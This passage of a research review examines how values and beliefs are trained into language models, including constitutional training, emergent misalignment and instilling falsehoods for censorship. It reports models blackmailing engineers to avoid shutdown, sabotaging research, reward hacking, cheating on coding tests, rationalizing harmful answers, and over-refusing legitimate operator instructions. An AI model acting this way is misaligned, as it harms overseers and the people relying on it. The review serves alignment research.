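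Activation directions might also offer an internal test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still affect behavior after post-training, with DPO accounting for most of the reduction in undesirable traits. A tester could check whether training moved a model along its existing direction for honesty or only changed how it talks about honesty. That would show how strongly the trait is active in the model, but not whether the model holds the value for its own sake. No experiment has yet tried this as a measure of depth.

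Models that learn reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, can become misaligned more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether implanting a belief that mixes fact and value could prevent this. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, written by the same process as Slocum and colleagues' documents, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. If the model had absorbed this idea, learning to hack rewards should not have implied a bad character, but the belief did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

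### One target, several depths

Because these tests measure different things, a target can pass one and fail another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to critique a passage that stated it. After the 164 contrary examples, the charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it chose crews mostly on price, so an auditor who only interviewed it would have missed the problem.

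Safety behavior is uneven in the same way. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls it "selectively sticky" because fine-tuning can remove it, yet on particular decisions a model may keep refusing when a legitimate operator instructs it otherwise. The study also found that fine-tuning models to follow the operator's policy sometimes made them more resistant. Similarly, some copies of Llama that Liu and colleagues trained to hold party opinions resisted prompts well but lost most of those opinions when the researchers weakened the last update. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the depth of safety training may have several dimensions.

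Depth is better reported as separate test results than as a single number, and which results matter depends on how the model is deployed. A company that publishes its model's parameters has to worry that anyone can fine-tune a copy. A censor who runs the model on its own servers can largely ignore that risk, but has to expect users who quote court records, ask for a timeline of the decade or try to start the model's answer for it. If each operator averaged the tests using its own weighting, the same results could rank a weapons refusal as deeper than a massacre denial for one operator and shallower for the other. A fair comparison puts both targets through the same tests and compares the results one test at a time.

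## Does a constitution that gives reasons take hold better than bare rules?

A censor can write a constitution as easily as a safety team can, and can include reasons in it. A censor hiding a massacre might write only that answers must agree with the official account, or might add that public order depends on a shared memory of the past. If models extend a rule to new situations only when the reason behind it is a good one, the censor is at a disadvantage. If any coherent reason is enough, giving reasons helps the censor as well as the safety team.

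### One principle instead of many

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution for its Claude models that clear rules make conduct predictable and easy to check. But it argues that no list of rules covers every case and that judgment adapts better to new ones.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment from the same company. The researchers wrote principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and used an AI judge's choices to train a preference model with 175 billion parameters. They trained another on little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity. The general version was slightly worse at discouraging the five traits. Crowdworkers rated an assistant trained with it almost as harmless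 as one trained on principles aimed at specific harms. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and many of the traits were recognizable only to the larger models.

A principle that short states only a value, so the model has to work out any rules that follow from it. Kundu and colleagues count this as a drawback, because it leaves important moral questions to an opaque system. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model to a judge whose precedents are its training data, and who turns to values such as justice when the precedents support more than one answer. On that comparison, "do what's best for humanity" works because the pretraining text contains a great deal about what is good for people. A censor's equivalent might be "do what's best for social harmony", and a model would interpret that using everything it had read about the phrase, including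 what critics of censorship say about it.

### Showing good conduct and explaining it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas that the company calls honeypots. In these tests, an AI agent has a goal and discovers an unethical way to protect it, such as blackmailing the engineer who is about to shut the agent down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

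The researchers first tried SFT on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction was to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The assistant behaved the same way in the new answers, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations, where before it had often just ignored the temptation.

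In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
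| The same, scaled up | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 3 million | 19% |

The last row concerns how the advice was written. Claude drafted each answer, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. Without the rewriting, the advice was nearly useless as training data.

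Training on advice also improved behavior more broadly. The model trained this way did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehavior. Training on the staged dilemmas had not improved results in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

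These results are good evidence that models learn more from answers that give reasons than from answers that don't, but weaker evidence about why. The extra instructions changed both the dispositions the answers showed and how much they explained, and the rewriting step improved everything about an answer. No dataset paired the same good conduct with a bad or irrelevant reason. Anthropic was also testing its own models against its own constitution, and its researchers warn that other companies may not get the same results.

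The team also taught the constitution through SDF, using documents about Claude's character and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. In this separate experiment, which had a different starting rate, a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories were about blackmail. They narrated a character's decisions and inner life to show motives as well as actions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which part matters, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. If so, the benefit would come from examples of good character rather than from the stated reasons.

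Even the best of this training did not get the model to fully adopt the constitution as its own. The model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### The same answers, two different lessons

Reasons can also determine what a model learns from examples that fit several values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about how the assistant should behave. Both sets of documents said that the assistant preferred certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set said this was because it liked affordable, accessible things, and the other said it was because it liked American things. The researchers then ran SFT on both copies with the same chats about cheese.

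The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and cheese chats together. The result held across four training runs.

This may be the section's most telling experiment for the critics' case, because the cheese preferences are arbitrary and neither reason is morally better than the other. A made-up rationale was enough to steer the generalization. An owner who wants free-market economics without the opinions that usually accompany it might therefore be able to train the assistant on documents explaining why it holds its economic views and which other views do not follow from them. Li and colleagues did not test a combination that cuts across familiar ideologies,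 so this remains a guess.

The tests used staged dilemmas like Anthropic's. The training documents explained why a fear of being shut down distorts judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on these documents and SFT on ordinary single-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 7%. Without the documents, SFT on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

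Much of the gain was in efficiency. When the training conversations had no written reasoning, the documents let the two models reach a given result with roughly 40 to 60 times fewer of them. But when Qwen3-32B trained on up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents as with them, scoring close to zero on the test both ways. So a trainer with enough good examples may not need the explanations, at least on tests this easy.

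### Explanations against more rules

Comparisons between bare rules and explained rules are confounded because the explained version is longer and says more. To control for this, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One had the rules alone, one added the values behind each rule, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with values. All three used the same amount of training data.

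Both additions improved behavior in the staged dilemmas. Their effects differed more on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Policy misuse | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Explanations helped more than extra detail here, but detail also helped, which suggests that bare rules work less well partly because they lack detail. All the explanations were sensible and written by people who wanted a safe model.

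### When later training rewards the opposite

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether reasons still help once further training works against the rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. The model must be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favor America, avoid helping anyone do serious harm, and never game an evaluation. They included the cheese and America preferences because the released model had neither, which makes them easy to track.

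The bare constitution gives no reasons for its rules. The assigned one says the rules bind because the constitution assigns them, and that they bind just as firmly even if the model can't see their point. The value-grounded one derives all its rules from loyalty to America. For example, it forbids helping with weapons because a model that hands out weapons recipes would let foreign competitors argue that American AI is too reckless to use.

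Each constitution took hold after training with documents, SFT and reinforcement learning scored by an AI judge. When asked why they recommended IBM over Fujitsu, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution, while the value-grounded model talked about keeping technology under American control.

Next, for the opposing training, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as math problems, with variables, constraints and a quantity to maximize. They rewarded full answers to the rewritten requests and penalized answers to the same requests when they were written in plain language. The table gives the results on rewritten requests that the models had not seen in training, pooled across the three constitutions.

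| | Released gpt-oss-20b | Models trained on a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before opposing training | 8% | at most 1.4% |
| After 60 steps | 82% | 60% |
| After 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |
| Harmful answers whose reasoning argued that the rules didn't apply, after 120 steps | 34% | 92% |

The constitutions slowed the damage but did not prevent it. Even when the constitution's judge scored most of the other requests during the opposing training, the harmful share reached 65% by step 120. Placing each model's constitution in its instructions afterwards lowered the share, but it stayed well above its original level.

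The rule against harm didn't cause the slowdown either. A model trained on the bare constitution without that rule reached 59% after 60 steps, about the same as the others. The models' starting rates of harmful answers are a more likely explanation. The researchers used GRPO, which needs some harmful answers to reward, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. If the rate before training is the chance that any one answer is harmful, the released model would have given at least one harmful answer to about 74% of rewritten requests, and a model starting at 1.4% would have done so for about 20%. The model without the harm rule also started below 1%, so it too had few harmful answers to reinforce at first.

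The reason given for the rules made little difference. After 60 steps, the three constitutions' averages lay between 55% and 64%. In one variant, where the constitution's judge scored only the plain-language requests, the assigned-rules model gave 25 to 31% harmful answers, compared with 45 to 65% for the other two. If understanding a rule protected it, the assigned-rules model should have done worse, but its advantage did not carry over to the other settings.

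### Excuses

The study takes its title from a model's reasoning about a request involving a shiv, which it decided was "just a small weapon". In other answers, the reasoning was that stealing credit card details was not violent, or that the user only wanted an analysis. Such excuses appeared about equally often under all three constitutions, even though all three, including the bare version, state that a harmful request stays harmful however it is worded.

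This looks like the policy misuse that value explanations nearly eliminated in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the results probably differ because of what the training rewarded. Nothing in their experiment rewarded an excuse, but in the opposing training the judge saw only the final answer, so any reasoning that ended in compliance became more likely. Khursheed and colleagues had also taught their models to consult the constitution while reasoning. Once such a model starts complying, it will tend to mention its rules and then explain them away, whereas the released model could often treat the request as an optimization problem without mentioning rules. Part of the gap between 92% and 34% may therefore reflect the habit of consulting rules rather than a greater willingness to rationalize.

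The same study rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models learned that as well. On one set of coding problems that only cheating could pass, the released model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The assigned-rules model ended at 52% and the value-grounded model at 13%. The researchers don't treat the value-grounded model's lower rate as a real advantage, because results varied so much between repeated runs. The study trained on each constitution only once, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

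One control result suggests that the value-grounded model may have learned to recite its reasons without absorbing them. After additional training that no longer rewarded harmful answers, the assigned-rules and value-grounded models still chose the listed cheeses at least 90% of the time, but they chose the American company only 19% to 89% of the time. The value-grounded constitution bases the cheese preference entirely on loyalty to America, so if the model had learned that loyalty as the reason for the preference, the two would probably have weakened together. The model seems to have learned the cheese list as a separate fact, though this evidence is only suggestive because the ranges combine two constitutions.

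### Can the findings be reconciled?

The studies conflict less than their summaries suggest, because they measure different things. Kutasov et al. and Li et al. test how well a target behavior generalizes to situations not covered in training. Khursheed et al. mainly test whether it persists when the model is rewarded for the opposite behavior.

Before the opposing training, their results lean in the same direction as the others. On a version of the staged dilemmas, the assigned-rules model took harmful actions in 9.6% of samples, the bare-rules model in 6.5% and the value-grounded model in 3.7%. The released model's rate was 2.4%, so only the value-grounded constitution avoided a clear increase. There was also very little misbehavior to remove, whereas Li and colleagues' models began at 68% and 54%, which left far more room for a good explanation to reduce it.

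Kutasov and colleagues followed some models through later reinforcement learning and found that the advantage of constitutional documents lasted. But that training rewarded harmlessness, which the constitution also encouraged. In OpenAI's test, unrelated training removed most of the effect of its documents. Baines and colleagues describe another 2026 study, in which constitutional documents helped in several settings but less when a model had to resist active pressure. The evidence suggests that reasons make a target easier to teach and help it generalize, but offer little protection against training that rewards the opposite.

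Model size might explain some of the remaining difference. Kundu and colleagues needed large models before a single general principle worked well, and Anthropic's experiments used commercial models, while gpt-oss-20b is small. But size can't explain all of it, because reasons shaped what an 8-billion-parameter Llama learned from the cheese chats.

The quality of the reasons is harder to assess. Anthropic's reasons were ethical, while loyalty to America is a strategic reason for honesty. Poor reasons may explain why gpt-oss-20b gained little from its value-grounded constitution, but the study can't be used to test this because it has no version with good ethical reasons. The cheese experiment counts against the idea that only good reasons work, but preferences about cheese are very different from refusing to commit blackmail.

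### What a censor's reasons would have to do

None of these studies compares a benign rationale with an authoritarian one. The closest is the value-grounded constitution, which justifies all its rules by loyalty to a nation. Khursheed and colleagues note that the same method could make a model favor any country. But a safety team would endorse most of that constitution's rules anyway.

A direct test would keep the rule fixed and change only the reason. Researchers could train two models to decline to discuss a massacre, using documents of the same length and quality. One set of documents would justify the rule as respect for the survivors' privacy, and the other as protection of the ruling party's reputation. The researchers would then measure how far each model's refusals spread to other topics and how well they held up when a user argued against the reason. Pretraining text contains many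 rebuttals of the second reason and few of the first, which might weaken the second model's refusals. But it also contains many defenses of the second reason, written by governments, so the outcome isn't obvious.

A constitution can openly explain a rule of silence, since one can believe that an event happened and still think it better not to discuss it. But if the stated reason for denying the massacre is that admitting it would cause unrest, that reason implies that the massacre took place. A model that learned this constitution well would know that it was lying, which Marks and colleagues expect to make an assistant less honest in general. The operator could avoid this by leaving out the reason, but would lose any benefit of giving one. The remaining option is to teach the model that the massacre never happened. The denial would then need no special justification, but this would work only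 if the model came to believe the falsehood.

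## Are true beliefs easier to instill than false ones?

To make a model sincerely deny the massacre, an operator has to make it believe something false. That might be hard because facts constrain one another, so a false claim should conflict with much of what the model has learned, while a true one should fit. If so, the strong form of the critics' claim would fail in a way that favors honest developers over propagandists.

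However, true claims might be easier to learn for several reasons. Truth itself might help, whatever the model has read before. Familiarity (agreement with the pretraining text) might help instead, as might coherence (coming with other claims that fit and explain the claim). Ordinary facts have all three properties, so a model's ease in learning them doesn't show which property is responsible. Claims with only some of these properties are more informative.

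| Claim to instill | True? | Familiar? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A country has moved its capital since the pretraining text ended | Yes | No | Yes, if the training data explain the move |
| A popular misconception | No | Yes | Often |
| The massacre never happened, stated flatly | No | No | No |
| The massacre never happened, with an invented history of the decade | No | No | Largely |

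### Teaching a model to answer wrongly

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to give wrong answers on four harmless subjects: math word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote the training data itself. A system prompt asked it for an incorrect answer to each question, and further prompts asked it three times to make that answer more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the team sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer is Madrid, and the worst is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

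The team removed the system prompts, then ran SFT on a separate copy of the model for each level of each subject, with correct answers as a control. To measure belief, they gave the original model multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the true and wrong options. To measure misalignment, they used the open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiment and a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute.

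In math, after training on the mildest wrong answers, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst, over 60% were. In every subject, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned its trained copy became. This correlation was above 0.8 on the insecure-code questions and above 0.7 on the institute's questions. General knowledge scores barely fell. The same pattern appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in Gemma 4 31B.

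After training, different measures of what the copies believed no longer agreed. Their free-form answers were about as wrong as their training data, but they still gave the true option the higher probability on multiple-choice questions. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well a linear probe for truth could tell answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between measures internal inconsistency. Both it and misalignment increased with the wrongness of the data. The copies' activations also shifted along directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

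### One false fact, taught in two ways

Companies wouldn't train a model on absurd trivia answers, but they do update single facts. The team therefore started with 20 facts, mostly recent news, and kept the 12 that the original model clearly treated as true. The other eight concerned events after its training data ended, so it had no belief to overturn.

For each fact, they again used system prompts, later deleted, to generate answers to a range of questions. For Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, for example, the "instructed-false" prompt described a model that answers questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never admits that this is false. The "immersive-false" prompt described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. A matching set of true answers served as the control.

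All the copies trained on false answers went on to assert the false claim. To see how much of the old belief survived, the researchers ran true and false statements of each fact through a truth probe and computed

$$b = \frac{\bar p_{\text{true}} - \bar p_{\text{false}}}{s},$$

where $\bar p_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{false}}$ are the average probe scores of the two kinds of statement and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. A large $b$ means that the truth still ranks well above the implanted claim. Below zero, the false claim has taken its place.

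Among the instructed-false copies, misalignment rose almost linearly with $b$, with a correlation of 0.96 on the insecure-code questions and 0.77 on the institute's questions. The copy trained on a falsehood about Pluto was an exception. It was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted, and the 0.96 correlation appears to exclude it.

The immersive version caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the immersive copies ended with $b$ below zero. The advantage was largest for basic, well-established facts, such as which ocean is the largest, and almost vanished for some recent news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Disbelief explains only part of this advantage, because misalignment in the immersive copies also rose more slowly with remaining belief.

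### Is disbelief the cause?

These results fit both the idea that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert what it doesn't believe and the persona account of emergent misalignment. Someone who gets one multiplication wrong has made an honest mistake, but someone who puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or lying. More absurd answers give a model better evidence that it is playing a prankster or a liar, and they are also the answers it believes least. The two explanations may even be the same, since lying means asserting what one knows to be false.

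The comparison between the two framings has another weakness, because a model instructed to mislead wrote one dataset and a model instructed to believe wrote the other. Liu and colleagues' student models picked up their teachers' leanings from unrelated answers, so the instructed-false answers might carry traces of the liar's role regardless of what the student believes. The evidence on this is mixed. A classifier based on word counts could tell the two datasets apart with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above chance, on a fact it hadn't seen. However, the instructed-false data lay further along the direction for sycophancy on all seven facts the team checked. An experiment in which the same writer produced both versions without being told to lie would help settle this.

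Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested only a light form of SFT, which trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. They did not test SDF, DPO or training that makes a model withhold information.

Ordinary screening would miss the problem, whatever its cause. A safety classifier flagged at most about 2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and an AI judge flagged at most about 1%, though both flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. Comparing the model's activations on the data with trait directions revealed that both versions contained falsehoods, but not which version would do more damage.

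### What contradiction costs

A false claim can also be slower to learn. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught GPT-2 and GPT-J models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the additions were simply new, the smallest model still got about 93% of the original facts right. When the additions contradicted facts the model had already learned, full fine-tuning needed twice as many passes through the data. It also reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to below 60%, even when the team changed only 10 to 100 facts.

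These models are small and old, and the effect may be weaker in large ones. But the experiment is still useful for studying familiarity, because the contradicting statements conflicted with statements the researchers had taught the model earlier, and nothing in the training procedure depended on which version was true. A simple classifier could also sort incoming statements into familiar, new and contradictory with about 95% accuracy, using the model's activations and the updates the statements would cause. A trainer could use this to find out in advance which claims would be hard to instill.

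Teaching a model new facts can also make it forget old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on people absent from pretraining quickly lowered a model's recall of people it had already learned about, while it learned the new facts more slowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) likewise traces some of a fine-tuned model's errors to forgetting known facts while it learns unknown ones. Adding true information therefore does some of the same damage as adding false information, though probably less.

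### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Testing whether truth itself makes a belief easier to instill requires a model with no earlier beliefs. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on math text in which each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

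The experiment was based on the idea that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Random errors take more space to store because the model has to memorize each one, whereas a consistent false rule, like the correct rule, needs storing only once. Training might therefore favor truth over scattered errors but not over a consistent falsehood.

Earlier tests of this kind compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, which flatters the truth. Suppose the wrong half of the text contains ten different errors in equal numbers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each error 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead measured

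$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

summing over every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. Copying the frequencies gives exactly 0.5.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%, while the single comparison would have put it at 77.6%. With the consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. In larger models of up to 3 billion parameters, the share stayed between 54% and 57% with random errors and close to 50% with the consistent rule. Real text gave a similar result. When half the Wikipedia paragraphs had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", the models preferred the true version no more than half the time.

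In these experiments, truth had no advantage over an equally common and equally consistent falsehood. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer's share there was 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. He also withdrew his earlier claim that compression accounts for the results. If it did, false rules that took more memory to store should have lost to the correct answer by more, but increasing the number of constants in a rule from 1 to 64 didn't help the correct answer. The results seem to depend on whether the model can predict the falsehood.

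The models preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Scattered errors were much less effective at the same ratio. When each correct answer appeared with four different random errors, the correct answer kept a 36% share, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

These are small models of arithmetic, and swapping names throughout Wikipedia is closer to a translation than to a lie, because it leaves the relations between things intact. Denying one massacre while leaving the rest of the record unchanged can't be as consistent, because the general's biography and the sanctions still point to the event. Someone instilling a false belief has to fabricate the consistency that a true belief already has.

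### Finding truth by looking for coherence

Large pretrained models do seem to have a usable idea of truth. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave models statements with no labels and searched for the set of labels, true or false, that made each one easiest to predict from the rest. For statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the quantity to raise was

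$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled statements}),$$

with a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one question true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the labels that Llama 3 70B arrived at worked as well for training as the correct ones. Asking the pretrained model directly often did no better than guessing.

This is better evidence for a truth advantage than the arithmetic experiments, because misconceptions are common in the pretraining text and the most coherent labeling still matched the truth. But the method finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance.

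Truth is not always the most prominent feature of a set of statements, so a search for coherence can sort them by political leaning instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. They tried several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' search that uses less compute. Most of the methods sorted the statements by politics even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

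An older result suggests that training a model to favor truth can also affect its political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using everyday facts, science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean shrank or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

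Neither political content nor writing style fully explained the left lean. At most about 2% of any dataset touched on politics, and the team had removed what they found. A simple model that counted short runs of words, and so could detect only style, showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets. Canavan and colleagues' result makes the link between truth and political leaning less surprising, since political leaning is evidently a strong pattern in how these models sort statements, but it doesn't explain why training for truth should push left. Left-leaning statements might also resemble the kinds of sources presented as reliable in pretraining text. Rewarding truth was not politically neutral, and an operator whose political position conflicts with this association may find that position harder to instill.

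### Where truth, familiarity and coherence part ways

Models can be trained to believe plausible falsehoods about recent events almost completely. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims about events after the model's training cutoff, and the original model already leaned towards many of them, so the truth was harder for it to believe. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded facts of this kind, so nobody has checked whether teaching such a falsehood causes misalignment, though their account predicts little or none.

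A true update can look just like a lie to a model that learned the old facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore warn that honest updates might also cause misalignment, though this is an inference, because they trained only on false contradictions. Clemente and colleagues point out that people who learned of Pluto's reclassification remembered both the old and new classifications, as well as when and why the change happened. An honest trainer can avoid contradicting what the model has read by explaining a change in the same way. But a liar can also invent such an explanation. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models, given a false claim in its prompt, dismissed the true account as outdated and invented authorities for the false one.

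The formula for the optimum implies that popular misconceptions are easy to instill, but their side effects are harder to predict. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that a large model can distinguish many misconceptions from truths even when it repeats the misconceptions. A model trained to insist on such a misconception might then be as internally inconsistent as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' copies. Their experiment would be worth running on misconceptions that the original model repeats by default.

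The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that truth itself makes a belief easier to instill. Familiarity has the strongest support as an explanation, because training a model to contradict what it has learned is slow and damaging whether or not what it learned is true. Coherence also helps, since coherent falsehoods take hold more deeply and with less harm. True beliefs usually have both advantages, because most pretraining text about documented events is accurate and true accounts are consistent with one another.

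### The propagandist's bill

Of the kinds of lie an operator can train into a finished model, a flat denial has the most drawbacks. It takes more training, risks damaging unrelated knowledge, and may make the chatbot misbehave on subjects the operator never considered. In the two cases where Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested instruction following, models given instructed-false training also scored five to eight points lower than models trained on the truth.

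Training the model on documents set in an invented history without the massacre should reduce the damage. The documents would have to explain the sanctions, the exiles and the general's early retirement, because any unexplained event is evidence against the invented history. Even coherent documents do some damage. Sutradhar and Roger's single-claim models became worse at telling real things from invented ones but showed no loss on standard tests of knowledge and math, so a censor who ran only those tests would miss the damage. Coherent documents also don't always work, and *Shallow Beliefs* found that they failed to implant a benign view of reward hacking.

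The operator could also tell a smaller lie, which a government might find almost as useful. In math, training on the mildest wrong answers caused far less misalignment than training on absurd ones, which suggests that a model would more easily learn that a few dozen people died than that nobody did.

Controlling the pretraining text does the most to make a falsehood easier to instill, because a falsehood repeated throughout the text is familiar to the model and contradicts no earlier belief. Krestnikov's results suggest that the operator could leave some true accounts in the text, as long as a single false version outnumbered them. A dozen conflicting cover stories would be much less effective. This approach requires the money to pretrain a model and enough power over publishers to keep the story consistent, and accounts of the massacre in other languages would still have to be kept out or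 outnumbered. A company's owner who fine-tunes someone else's model has neither advantage. That owner may prefer to have the model decline to discuss the subject, though Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether training a model to withhold information has side effects of its own.

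## What do models trained to a state's or an owner's line show?

Some commercial chatbots follow a political line, and they show what operators with large budgets have managed outside the laboratory. Chinese developers must follow the state's line by law. In the United States, Elon Musk has had Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, changed because he disliked its answers. Outsiders see only these chatbots' answers, unlike researchers in a laboratory experiment, who choose the target and know exactly how they taught it.

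### What Chinese regulators require

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an article from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

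According to the same 2024 report, cited by Ball and Hackemann, providers must also prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check whether a model's answers are "safe", in addition to the 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, about half of them political, that the model must decline.

A newer national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. According to a summary by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse. Testers draw 300 of them, and the service must refuse at least 95%. It must also give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 other test questions. These numbers are far smaller than the reported ones, so regulators may demand more in practice than the written minimum. They may also demand less, because CSET, a research center at Georgetown University,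 doubts in the introduction to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

A model that refused every political question would not satisfy the regulator. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that the February 2024 technical document on which the standard builds includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. The document also caps refusals at 5% on a set of questions that a model ought to answer. A developer therefore needs approved answers as well as refusals, which may be one reason newer Qwen models assert the official account where older ones declined to answer.

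Hundreds of registered services are good evidence for the weak form of the critics' claim but poor evidence for the strong form, because the test checks only whether a service gives the right kind of answer to a sample of questions. A service with a simple keyword filter could pass as easily as one with a deeply trained model.

### Refusals and falsehoods

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. They took the topics from events censored on social media, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

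The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weak technology can't explain most of it. Asking in English lowered refusal rates, but by less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which suggests the regulation mattered. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain the difference.

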